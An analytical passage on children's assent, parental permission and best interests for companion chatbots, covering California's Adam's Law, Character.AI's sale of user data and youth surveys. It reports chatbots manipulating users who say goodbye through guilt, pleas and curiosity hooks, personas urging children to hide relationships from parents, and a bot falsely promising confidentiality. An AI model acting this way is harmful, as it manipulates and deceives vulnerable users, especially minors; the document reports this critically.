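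A chatbot company mostly sees text and timing. If Leah stops replying for three days, she may be unhappy with the chatbot or away on a school trip. Some signs are clearer, such as turning off notifications or writing that she keeps meaning to go to sleep. The company could respond cautiously by having the chatbot send fewer messages and stop ending its replies with questions. This would do Leah little harm if the company had misread her, whereas a message saying that the chatbot misses her would put pressure on a girl who may be trying to stop.

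### Assent to a relationship that continues

Unlike a blood test, Leah's relationship with the chatbot has no planned end, and the product may change several times while she uses it. Anyone seeking her assent would first have to explain the chatbot at her level, before it began to act as a companion. They could tell her that the program will sound as if it cares about her but has no feelings, and that the company keeps what she writes. Someone would then need to check that she had understood.

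Leah would also need a real option to decline. She came for help with chemistry, so if refusing the companion features meant losing the homework assistant, she would have a strong reason to agree to something she didn't want.

Her first answer could not cover features that did not yet exist. The table below illustrates what asking again might involve.

| Change to the chatbot | What Leah would need to know | What she should keep if she says no |
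|---|---|---|
| It starts to remember earlier conversations | What it keeps, who can read it and how to delete it | The same chatbot, starting afresh each time |
| It gains a voice | That a voice may make it feel more like a person, and whether the company stores recordings | Text conversations |
| It starts to message her first | Why the company wants this and how often it will happen | A chatbot that waits for her to write |
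| An update alters its personality | What will change and when | Time to say goodbye, and a way to save or delete her conversations |

An adult who asks a 14-year-old whether she would like a romance does something wrong by asking, whatever she answers. Although a chatbot is not an adult, adults run the company that writes its questions, and it's hard to see why they should be free to ask this one through a romantic persona.

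Asking too often would defeat the purpose, because people click through notices they see every week. The company could ask only about changes that affect how close the chatbot feels or what happens to Leah's data. If she doesn't respond, a new feature should stay off. Failing to object is not assent, so a notice telling her that she agrees by continuing to chat would not qualify.

### Asking again as the child grows up

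Leah will change too. Biobanks may keep a child's samples for decades, so they have had to decide what to do when the donor grows up. Kasperbauer and Halverson describe a group of American research sites that all tried to contact young donors when they turned 18. If a site could not reach someone, it usually removed the identifying details and kept the sample. One site let 13- to 17-year-olds tick a box in advance to choose whether it should keep or destroy the sample in that case. It discarded the samples of younger children it could not reach.

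Bioethicists disagree about whether biobanks need to ask participants for consent again at 18. McGregor and Ott, whose participants understood biobanking about equally well at all ages from 12 to 24, think this is unnecessary. One argument for asking again is that parents tend to dominate the original conversation. Another is that teenagers' values change, so a person of 18 may see the same facts differently. Berkman and colleagues suggest that if the aim is to support autonomy, biobanks may need to ask at several stages, not only at 18.

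Of 211 adolescents in British Columbia, 55% thought it important or very important for a biobank to ask donors for consent again when they reach adulthood, but 54% would let it keep the samples if it couldn't reach them. In an American study, 15- to 17-year-olds thought that asking again mattered most for children who had joined between the ages of 8 and 12, because they might have forgotten about it or disagreed with their parents at the time.

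The main objection to asking biobank donors for consent again is practical, because donors move house and biobanks lose touch with them. This objection hardly applies to a chatbot company whose user writes every night. The company could ask a 16-year-old whether she still wants it to keep what she wrote at 14. She might want to keep the companion but delete those messages.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

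People in research studies can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Some companion apps respond to users who are leaving with messages like "You're leaving already?" A researcher who said this to a child withdrawing from a study would be putting improper pressure on her.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, 11% to 23% included a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest ones. The researchers then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations on each app, the AI model GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye. Two people classified the apps' replies to the goodbyes.

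Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Most often, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, it claimed to need the user, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no such replies, so a companion app evidently doesn't have to manipulate users who want to leave.

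To see whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie's reply varied at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average number of further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
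| She needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| The user owes her an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| She grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| She has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

People stayed out of curiosity when Jessie hinted at something more, and some wrote back to complain because they were angry. They did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. Of 250 people who replied at least once, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One participant reassured Jessie that she had "been more than enough".

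In another experiment, people who read the curiosity line were no more inclined to stop using the app than those who read a neutral goodbye, although they found it more manipulative. The most effective tactic was among the least likely to drive users away, so companies may have little commercial reason to drop it.

All the participants were adults, with an average age in the forties, and De Freitas and colleagues leave adolescents to future research. The delays were also short, at a minute and a half, and the experiments don't show that anyone became unable to quit an app. But participants had known Jessie for at most fifteen minutes. Guilt did not explain why they stayed, and the researchers suspect that guilt needs a closer relationship. A 14-year-old who has confided in a companion for two months could find a plea not to leave much harder to ignore. Even if the plea delayed her by only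 a minute, it would be a poor response to a child who has just said she wants to stop.

### Character.AI's closure to minors and its sale

A company can also end the relationship. In late October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters. It first limited these users to two hours of chat a day, then shut off the chats by 25 November and offered other features, such as interactive stories.

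Evidence of how young users reacted is mostly anecdotal. In posts that journalists quoted at the time, some self-described teenagers were angry or disappointed. A few were also relieved, because they thought they were addicted. Such posts can't show how common either reaction was.

The closure overrode what many young users wanted, which may have been justified if the chats were dangerous. Spriggs discusses the bioethicists Navin and Wasserman, who hold that acting against a child's preference always involves a moral loss, even when it is right. They say adults should acknowledge that loss by apologising or expressing regret. Character.AI apologised to its young users and gave them about four weeks' notice.

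Character.AI kept records of the chats after shutting them off. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale. According to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026), the sale was to include private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, along with location-related data and the risk scores the company had given some users. Forty-two attorneys general objected that the company had promised not to sell users' data and that the proposed terms did not restrict what a buyer could do with it.

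*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), summarizing press reports, notes that the company replied that its privacy policy allowed the transfer. But a chatbot posing as a therapist had told testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me," as quoted by Jones (2026) in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*. A child who confided on that understanding had not agreed to what the company's policy allowed.

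Most of the states and the federal official who oversees bankruptcies asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it. The company also tried to conceal who was backing the leading bidder, Smirks and Pangs, a firm that was one day old when the company selected it. The judge made the company name the investor, Octave Advisors, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

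Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. Character.ai said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that adults would keep their characters and chat histories, and that the buyer would not receive under-18 users' accounts or associated data. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

This is a considerable concession, but it leaves gaps. The company did not say in its announcement whether it would delete the minors' data that it does not transfer. It also did not mention users who have turned 18 since they wrote to the characters. A girl who confided in a character at 16 may now hold an adult account, and her old conversations could pass to the buyer without anyone asking her. The attorneys general wanted the court to protect everything that users wrote as minors, which would cover her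 old conversations.

The buyer will also get the company's AI models. Jones argues that the company may have built these from data it had no right to collect, and wanted the court to pause the sale until the court knew how they were built. If the company trained its models on children's conversations, withholding the accounts would not undo that.

### Whether assent alone gives a company permission

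Suppose a company explained its chatbot clearly to Leah, let her decline the memory feature, asked for her agreement again after each change, and had the chatbot simply say goodbye when she did. She would be much better off than with most of the apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested. It is less clear that her agreement would permit the company to store her confidences or simulate affection for her.

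On Spriggs's account, a child's assent is not enough on its own, because it shows respect for the child but leaves her protection to someone else. American research rules take the same approach. An ethics board can waive parental permission where it would not reasonably protect the children, for instance in a study of neglected or abused children, but it must substitute another form of protection. For some studies of children in state care, each child must have an advocate who acts in the child's best interests throughout the study and has no ties to the researchers. The company that runs Leah's chatbot could not fill that role, because it has an interest in her answer. Leah still needs nobody's authorisation to tell a chatbot about her day.

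A competent 17-year-old is a harder case, because Cheah and Parker would treat her agreement as consent. Their view seems right for at least some features, if someone other than the company decides how to judge her competence.

The company should stop if a younger user refuses, but to go ahead it needs a suitable adult's approval as well as the user's agreement. For Leah, that adult would usually be a parent, but she may not want to ask her parents because she writes to the chatbot about their quarrels.

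## Parents' permission and the teenager's privacy

Asking a parent to consent on a child's behalf may work badly for Leah, but it works better for many other children, and the law has good reasons to rely on parents.

### What parents can authorise

When a child can't decide for herself, law and medicine normally presume that her parents will act in her interests, because they usually know her well, care how she turns out, and will be there if something goes wrong. Leah's mother knows, as a company doesn't, that Leah clings to new friends and sleeps badly after an argument. Parents make mistakes, but a court would be slow to decide, and the company has a stake in the decision.

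Spriggs's view that a parent's permission exists to protect the child also implies a limit, because permission that exposes the child to serious harm defeats that purpose. No parent can consent to sex on a 14-year-old's behalf, for example. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a woman who had let her 9-year-old niece, who was in her care, sell religious magazines on the street. Both considered this a religious duty, but the court held that a state could still restrict child labour. American research rules similarly prevent parents from volunteering a healthy child for a study that carries more than minimal risk and offers the child no benefit, unless the federal government specially approves the study.

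A parent's permission also needs to be informed. If a company hides why its chatbot ends so many replies with a question, Leah's parents know no more about it than she does.

### The history of Adam's Law

California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies to have a protocol for users who mention suicide and to give minors certain notices. He vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) quotes his concern that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products.

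Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure. They halted it after child safety groups and others objected to its content and the process, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). Legislators used the proposal as a starting point for SB 1119, which they called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*.

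Newsom signed the law on 10 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties begin on 1 July.

### What parents can and cannot change

The enacted text of SB 1119 (GovBuddy, 2026) treats everyone under 18 as a child and defines companion chatbots by what they can do, not by how companies market them. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that SB 1119 probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, so Leah's homework assistant may well count.

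A company can avoid most of the duties by excluding minors. If it admits them, the following rules apply.

| Matter | Under 16 | 16 and 17 | Can a parent change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, or encouraging reliance for emotional support | Company must take reasonable measures to prevent it | Same | No |
| Persistent memory | Off | Off, unless the company has effective safeguards | Yes |
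| Saved conversations that the user can continue | Apparently off, as a form of memory | Allowed if the company doesn't use them to build a lasting profile | Yes, for under-16s |
| Push notifications | Off | Off | Yes |
| Longest single session | One hour | One hour | Yes |
| Total time per day | Two hours | Two hours | Yes |
| Blocking the child's access entirely | Company must give parents this control | No such requirement | Not applicable |

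The first row lists only some of the conduct that companies must try to prevent. They must also try to prevent a chatbot from claiming to understand a child because of their special relationship, flattering her excessively, discouraging her from taking breaks, or presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. The same duty covers encouraging her to hide her use or get around parental controls. The law also forbids companies to sell personal information gathered from a child through the chatbot.

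Parents cannot waive any of these protections. From July 2027, a parent in California could not allow a chatbot to pursue a romance with their child, even if parent and child both wanted it. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* reports that a Florida bill that failed in 2026 would have let parents override its protections against manipulative features. The parental controls that OpenAI launched in 2025 reduce romantic and sexual role-play on a linked teenager's account, but the parent can turn this protection off.

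The law does not prohibit companies from programming chatbots to simulate "emotional intimacy, affection, or friendship" with children, although CFT, a teachers' union, asked legislators for such a ban. A chatbot may comfort a child who has had a bad day. It is less clear whether it may tell her that it is always there to listen, which is kind but could encourage her to rely on it. Some parents would want that warmth, since most of those with a preference in Kim, Xie and Yang's study chose the relational style for their child.

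Parents have more choice over the default settings. A linked parent can adjust each one, presumably in either direction, so one parent could allow memory and another could cut the daily limit to 20 minutes. The law does not require the parent to consult the child or give a reason. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults remain.

Adam's Law therefore doesn't require children to get their parents' permission to use a companion chatbot, although COPPA generally requires a parent's consent to collect data from a child under 13. Under Adam's Law, Leah would need a parent's permission only to make the chatbot more persistent. Similarly, as discussed earlier, she is free to write down how she feels, but the company needs authorisation to reuse what she writes.

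The time limits fit that distinction less well. TechNet, an industry group, objected to applying them to a 17-year-old who uses a general-purpose assistant for school. Under the final law, a student could use up the two hours in an evening of studying and would then need a parent to extend the limit to continue. A limit that counted only personal conversation would avoid this, but the company would have to sort a teenager's messages by how intimate they were.

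The rules for 16- and 17-year-olds are harder to follow. A 16-year-old can reopen and continue a conversation about her parents' divorce, as long as the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of her. The law also seems to let a company turn memory on by default for this age group if it has safeguards, such as controls that stop the chatbot from using memory to prolong earlier conversations on risky topics. The drafting is awkward, though, because another clause requires companies to disable memory for all children unless a parent changes the setting.

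### Notices that the chatbot is an AI

Under SB 243, a company that knows a user is a minor must disclose that she is talking to an AI. In a continuing conversation, it must remind her at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that she should take a break. Adam's Law repeals these rules. From July 2027, companies must instead repeat the notice "periodically during extended interactions", in language and a format appropriate to a child.

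The new law sets no interval for reminders, though a three-hour reminder would rarely appear if most sessions end after an hour. The repeal seems to take effect in January, six months before the new notices begin. During those six months, the remaining rule for all users requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human.

A company could comply by telling Leah that she is talking to an AI, which she already knows, and such labels had little effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The rule against claiming to have emotions may matter more, because a banner reading "This is an AI" is unlikely to work above a message in which the AI says it missed her.

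### The crisis rule

Companies must refer a child to a crisis service when she needs one. If a company decides that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must also do at least one of two things:

- notify the parent, if the child's account is linked to a parent's;
- give the child a quick way to connect directly with the 988 crisis line or an equivalent.

The company can notify the parent only if this does not risk "a threat of serious harm to the child", and it must tell the child that it is doing so. It must also tell children with linked accounts beforehand that a parent may receive an alert.

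An earlier draft would have required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if the account showed a substantial risk of any covered harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2026). Covered harms included severe emotional harm and serious invasions of privacy, so parents might have received alerts about bullying or a leaked photograph. The final version limits alerts to emergencies and always lets the company use the crisis line instead.

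That flexibility protects a child whose parent is dangerous, but it also means a parent who has linked accounts may not be told when their child is in immediate danger. A mother who links the accounts expecting a warning may wrongly believe the law guarantees one.

A separate rule requires a company to notify a parent, if practicable, when it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of her conversations with the chatbot, even if nobody linked the accounts. The company must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. This rule does not repeat the exception for children whose parents might hurt them, perhaps because legislators assumed that a parent would learn of such an injury anyway. A company could argue that notifying a dangerous parent is not "practicable", but that word normally refers to whether the company can reach the parent, not whether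 doing so is safe.

### Emancipated minors

In California, minors can become legally independent of their parents, or emancipated, through marriage, military service or a court order. An emancipated 16-year-old can sign a lease and consent to surgery. Adam's Law accordingly does not count her mother or father as a "parent", so they cannot link their chatbot account to hers or change her settings.

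But she is under 18, so she is still a child under the law. Only a parent can change the default settings, and she no longer has one for this purpose. Read literally, the law lets her consent to an operation, but nobody can extend her daily chatbot limit until she turns 18. Legislators may not have intended this, and they could fix it by letting emancipated minors change their own settings.

### What parents can find out

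Changing a child's settings is different from reading her conversations. Adam's Law does not require companies to show parents what a child writes, but other arrangements give parents more access.

Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced a federal bill, the CHATBOT Act, in April 2026. It would require family accounts for children under 13, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026). The digital rights group EFF objects that, when seeking parents' consent for teenagers, companies would also have to offer the parents an account with a "full record of the conversations and activity". Parents would receive an alert if a teenager tried to get around the controls.

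OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes a more limited system for ChatGPT. Either the parent or the teenager sends an invitation and the other must accept it, so the teenager can refuse. The parent can then turn off memory or set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. If the system detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and contact the parents if they see signs of acute distress. OpenAI promises to share only what parents need to keep the teenager safe.

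| Arrangement | What a parent of a teenager can learn |
|---|---|
| CHATBOT Act (proposed) | Everything in the conversations, and any attempt to get around the controls |
| Meta's parental controls | Summaries of the teenager's chats |
| OpenAI's parental controls | That the teenager has unlinked the account or shows signs of acute distress |
| Adam's Law | Possibly that there is an imminent threat of self-harm; after serious self-harm, that it has happened |

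The last row leaves out an indirect way parents might see a child's conversations. Adam's Law preserves their existing right to request a child's personal information under California's general privacy law, and that information may include the conversations. An earlier draft would have limited this risk by making companies delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. The final law only stops the chatbot from using old conversations in new ones, so the company may still have the old ones when a parent asks.

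Deleting everything after two days would also make a company much harder to hold to account. The Raines, for example, based their case partly on their son's conversations with ChatGPT.

### How medicine handles adolescents' records

American doctors face a similar conflict. Federal privacy rules normally let parents see a child's medical records, but if the minor could lawfully consent to the care alone, state law decides what parents may see. A clinician may also refuse access if she reasonably believes that the parent has abused the child or that access could endanger the child.

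California protects teenagers further. From the age of 12, they can consent to outpatient counselling if the clinician thinks they are mature enough. The clinician must involve the parents unless, after talking to the child, the clinician decides that this would be inappropriate. Parents have no right to inspect records of care that the child could consent to. The clinician can also withhold other records if letting the parents see them would damage the clinician's relationship with the child or the child's safety or psychological well-being.

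England reached a similar position through Gillick. In 2006 Sue Axon, a mother of two teenage girls, argued that doctors should have to tell parents before giving a girl under 16 advice about contraception or abortion. The High Court disagreed, partly because girls might stay away from doctors who could not promise confidentiality.

A Californian 12-year-old may be able to see a counsellor in confidence, while a 15-year-old would need a parent to turn on a chatbot's memory. This difference makes sense because counsellors can lose their licences and must report suspected child abuse to the authorities. Adam's Law places no such reporting duty on chatbot companies, and it requires them to try to stop ordinary chatbots from diagnosing or treating children. Medical confidentiality serves the patient's care, but a chatbot company that keeps a child's secret may also be protecting itself from parents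 who would object to its product.

In a December 2025 letter to AI companies, 42 attorneys general described reports of chatbots with adult personas that pursued romantic relationships with children and told them to hide the relationships from their parents. An adult asking a girl to keep their friendship secret is very different from a doctor agreeing not to tell her mother about a prescription.

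One way to respect both concerns would be to tell parents that a child uses a companion chatbot, and for how long, without letting them read the conversations. Many parents already treat diaries this way. This approach would not help a child who would be in danger if their parents knew even that much, such as a boy who uses a chatbot designed for gay teenagers.

### A 15-year-old who cannot tell his parents

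Daniel, a hypothetical 15-year-old, lives in California in late 2027. He has told nobody that he is gay, because his father speaks about gay people with contempt. One night he tells a general-purpose chatbot.

If nobody has linked his account, Adam's Law protects his secret fairly well. He doesn't need permission to write, and nothing he has said is an emergency. The chatbot can reply kindly and suggest a school counsellor or a helpline. But the next night it won't be able to draw on what he told it. To turn on memory, he would have to ask a parent to link an account, and his father might want to know why he needed it.

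If Daniel's father has already linked the accounts, he can change the settings but has no automatic right under Adam's Law to read the messages, though a father in California might still get them through a data request. Under the CHATBOT Act as EFF describes it, Daniel's father could read all of them. EFF (2025) warned that requiring parents' permission for social media could reveal young people's sexuality or gender identity to unsupportive parents. The risk is greater with a chatbot, since teenagers often tell it things they would never post.

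Suppose Daniel also writes that his father hits him. A teacher or therapist who heard this would have to report it, but the chatbot company would not. The law requires the company to take reasonable measures so that the chatbot does not discourage him from telling a suitable adult, and it expressly allows the chatbot to give him information about abuse. Whether the chatbot should do more is a difficult question. An automatic report could bring help, but it could also result from a misunderstanding or fiction, and Daniel might stop confiding in anyone if a social worker arrived without warning.

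A week later, Daniel writes that he is going to kill himself that night. The company has to decide whether alerting his father would put Daniel in serious danger. Its best evidence is his earlier message about being hit, which it may use despite the ban on memory because the law exempts information necessary for a child's safety. But the company has little time, and it might miss the message or doubt it. The safest course is to connect Daniel directly to a crisis line, which satisfies the law without telling his father anything.

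The same course could be wrong for another boy. If his parents are kind and asleep in the next room, they may be the only people who can reach him in time. OpenAI would rather risk a false alarm than stay silent. That is reasonable for most families, provided the staff who review an alert also ask who will receive it. A teenager could help by choosing a trusted adult in advance, perhaps an aunt, to be contacted in a crisis. Adam's Law doesn't include this option, but a company could add it.

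### Whether parents know about the chatbot and use the controls

Parental permission can protect children only if their parents know what they are permitting. In Pew's autumn 2025 survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did. Most parents said they would not be comfortable with their teenager using a chatbot for emotional support, so some teenagers who confide in one have good reason to expect that telling their parents would mean having to stop.

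Even parents who know about parental controls may seldom use them. At a US Senate hearing in January 2024, Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, said that about 20 million American teenagers used Snapchat and about 200,000 parents used its Family Center, which lets parents restrict the My AI chatbot. That is roughly one parent for every 100 teenagers. Snapchat is mainly a messaging app, so the figure may not apply to companion chatbots, and no comparable figure seems to be public for ChatGPT.

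Adam's Law is meant to increase these numbers. Companies must promote the controls with reminders and tutorials, and by 2028 they must begin testing whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. The default two-hour limit also gives parents a new reason to link an account, because their children will ask them for more time. But a parent who links an account to end an argument about the limit may not think carefully about the memory settings.

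*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that good parental controls serve children better than bans or sweeping restrictions because families and children differ. The argument is strong when parents are attentive. A mother may know, as no legislature could, that her shy 15-year-old practises difficult conversations with a chatbot and then has them with real people. The argument is much weaker when parents are absent, frightened of technology or contributing to the child's problems.

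### Children whose parents cannot help

The children who most need an adult's judgement may be the least likely to get it from a parent. A girl who confides in a chatbot because her parents ignore her cannot rely on them to supervise her use of it. A boy in foster care may have no parent who can act for him, and his foster carer may not be the legal guardian that Adam's Law requires. Other parents will give permission just to keep a child quiet. A law that relied on permission alone would leave the girl and the boy without access, and it would not protect children whose parents agree so readily.

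Adam's Law avoids the worst of this because its protections apply even if a parent does nothing. An unsupervised child gets the strictest settings, and no parent can allow simulated romance. Children such as Daniel lose out because they would benefit from a looser setting but cannot safely ask for it.

He may not lose much. Two hours a day is plenty of time to confide in a chatbot, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial, people mostly did not become more attached when the model remembered earlier conversations. But having to explain every night that his father hits him is a burden. At 16 he could reopen an old conversation instead, but until then the law gives him no alternative to a parent's permission.

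Other areas of law provide alternatives to a parent's permission, as American research rules do for neglected or abused children. Many states that require a parent's consent to a minor's abortion let the girl ask a judge instead. A court hearing would be excessive for chatbot memory, but a school counsellor or doctor could approve the memory after talking to Daniel alone. That adult would have no stake in how much he used the chatbot, and would also learn that he needed help at home.

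## Weighing a minor's best interests

A counsellor deciding whether Daniel's chatbot could remember him would need a standard, as would a parent, a court or a legislature. The usual standard in law and medicine is the child's best interests. Applying it to companion chatbots requires evidence of how they affect children, and most of that evidence is new and does little to establish cause and effect.

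### The best interests standard

Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" whenever courts, legislatures, public authorities or welfare institutions take actions that concern children. Those interests therefore carry great weight but aren't always decisive. English law goes further in court decisions about a child's upbringing, where the Children Act 1989 makes the child's welfare the court's paramount consideration.

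General Comment 14 (2013), by the Committee on the Rights of the Child, defines best interests as a right that a child can claim, a principle for interpreting unclear laws, and a rule of procedure that requires decision-makers to show how they weighed the child's interests. Decision-makers should consider the child's views, identity, family ties, safety, vulnerability, health and education. A decision about one child should depend on that child's circumstances. Legislators should consider the circumstances of all the children a law would affect and assess its likely effects in advance.

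General Comment 25 (2021) applies the best-interests standard to the design and management of online services. It also asks governments to ensure that nobody uses automated systems to influence children's emotions or behaviour. This restriction fits a chatbot that acts hurt when a child logs off much better than one that cheers up a sad child. Taken literally, it would stop both, but the Committee can hardly have meant to stop the second.

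Doctors use the same standard. Allen and colleagues describe a hypothetical patient, Emily, an 11-year-old gymnast with a curved spine. The curve has worsened despite two years in a brace, and her surgeons recommend fusing the spine, which could reduce her flexibility. Her father favours the operation, her mother prefers to continue with the brace, and Emily is torn. The adults must weigh her health, her love of gymnastics and her own wishes together, and if they can't agree, a court can decide. Allen and colleagues add that parents can observe and interpret a child's needs but don't know them firsthand, as adult patients know their own.

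### Two rival standards

In 2004 the American paediatrician Douglas Diekema argued that the best interests standard is vague and that nobody applies it literally. Parents may, for example, choose an ordinary school over an excellent one, or move house for a job when staying would suit the child better. He proposed instead a harm principle, under which the state should override parents' medical decisions only when those decisions put the child at significant risk of serious harm. The harm must also be imminent, the intervention must be necessary and likely to work, and no less intrusive option should be available. Under this principle, a court could not overrule Emily's mother just because surgery was somewhat better than a brace.

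In 2017 the parents of Charlie Gard, a baby with a rare genetic disease, wanted to take him abroad for experimental treatment. They argued that an English court could stop them only if their plan risked causing him significant harm. The Court of Appeal rejected this threshold and held that the test was his best interests.

Diekema wanted to protect parents from officials who think they know better. A chatbot company has no comparable claim to raise a child in its own way, so a regulator who waited for serious harm before restricting the company would give it a freedom that Diekema meant for families.

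The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, but only if they cause significant harm. In a 2026 report, the European consumer organisation BEUC and a legal clinic at Sciences Po, a French university, object that this permits manipulation up to a point. They also note that the ban does not count loneliness as a vulnerability. It therefore protects a lonely 13-year-old because of his age, but does not protect an adult on the grounds of loneliness.

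The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed another standard in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). A child can use some rights, such as choosing a career or a religion, only later. Feinberg thought adults hold these rights in trust and can violate them by closing off options before the child grows up. He discussed Amish parents who wanted to take their children out of school at about 14, which the US Supreme Court had allowed in 1972. An education that prepares a child for only one way of life may leave her unable to choose another.

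No upbringing can keep every option open, though. A girl who trains as a gymnast for 20 hours a week gives up chances to become good at other things, and surgery would close off some of Emily's options while protecting others. The right to an open future is most useful against choices that are hard to reverse or that damage abilities a person needs in almost any life, such as the ability to make friends.

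### A lonely 13-year-old

Ravi, a hypothetical 13-year-old, changed schools in January. He eats lunch alone, and most evenings he tells a chatbot about his day. The table shows how each standard would probably treat some things the chatbot could do.

| What the chatbot does | Best interests | Harm principle | Open future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforts him after a bad day | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
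| Helps him rehearse asking a classmate to sit with him | Encouraged | Allowed | Encouraged |
| Remembers what he has told it | Allowed if this helps him | Allowed | Allowed if he can delete it later |
| Tells him every night that it missed him | Not allowed if a plainer message would comfort him as well | Allowed unless evidence shows a risk of serious harm | Not allowed if it makes him less likely to seek friends |
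| Discourages him from joining a club | Not allowed | Not allowed if it leaves him severely isolated | Not allowed |
| Takes part in sexual role-play | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The standards agree about comfort and sex. They differ most over the nightly message, the kind of feature companies are most likely to defend as harmless. Under the harm principle, anyone who objects to the message has to show that it is dangerous. Under the best interests standard, it is enough that a safer message would do the same good. The open future standard depends on what Ravi will be like at 18 if he spends these years confiding in a chatbot, and nobody has yet followed children for that long.

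### Surveys of children's mental health

Children who ask AI for emotional support or advice about relationships are more likely to have serious emotional problems than children who don't. Bonnesen, Krygsman and colleagues surveyed 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 to 12 between May 2025 and March 2026. About 21% had asked AI for this kind of help. By the researchers' measure, 57.7% of this group had serious emotional problems, against 29.2% of the students who had not asked, according to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*.

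Students who used AI for emotional support were about twice as likely to have emotional problems. Medical Dialogues' *Seeking emotional support from generative AI may signal psychological distress in kids* gives the ratio as 1.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.91 to 2.04, so chance is not a plausible explanation. After the researchers adjusted for demographics, loneliness, feeling that they matter to others, and use of AI for schoolwork, emotional problems were still 26% more common among these students.

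The drop from 98% to 26% suggests that much of the gap reflects other differences between the groups, such as loneliness. But if chatbots make some students lonelier, adjusting for loneliness would hide part of the harm. The remaining 26% could also exist because unhappy students seek out chatbots. The researchers surveyed each student only once and acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the unhappiness or the chatbot use came first.

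The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 American children aged 9 to 17. Those who used AI when they were distressed were more likely to report poor mental health and past suicidal thoughts or attempts, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Some of those attempts may have happened before the child had ever used a chatbot, so the survey can't show whether AI use contributed to them.

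Researchers can question the same children more than once to separate cause from effect. In *AI Technology panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese students, with an average age of 13, in the spring and autumn of 2022. They measured depression, anxiety and dependence on AI, which included failed attempts to cut down and feeling upset without it.

Students who were more depressed in spring tended to be more dependent on AI in autumn, even after the researchers allowed for how dependent they had been in spring. The effect was modest: a student whose depression score was one standard deviation higher scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on dependence. The link from dependence to later depression was only about a fiftieth of a standard deviation and was not statistically significant. Using AI to escape problems or avoid being alone partly explained the link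 from depression to dependence. Using it for fun or for information did not.

This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that chatbots make happy children depressed. But the evidence is old, and Huang and colleagues counted voice assistants such as Siri as AI. Asking Siri for the weather in 2022 was very different from confiding in a current chatbot. Two measurements a few months apart also cannot rule out a third cause, such as bullying that got worse over the summer. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that newer preliminary data suggest that troubled children seek out AI and that AI then adds to their troubles.

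### What children type to chatbots

Surveys also depend on what children are willing to admit. For *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (2026), Maheux and colleagues analysed what 3,363 American children typed into AI apps, as recorded by a keyboard that came with a parental monitoring service. A language model sorted the text by theme, and people reviewed the results. The data covered 42,355 app-days, each representing one child's use of one app on one day.

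On 62% of these days, the child used AI as a tool, for example for homework. Sexual role-play and violence each appeared on 15%, romantic role-play on 8% and friend-like conversation on 6%. Sexual, romantic and violent themes were relatively more common among younger users. Children wrote the most on days that involved violence, followed by sexual role-play.
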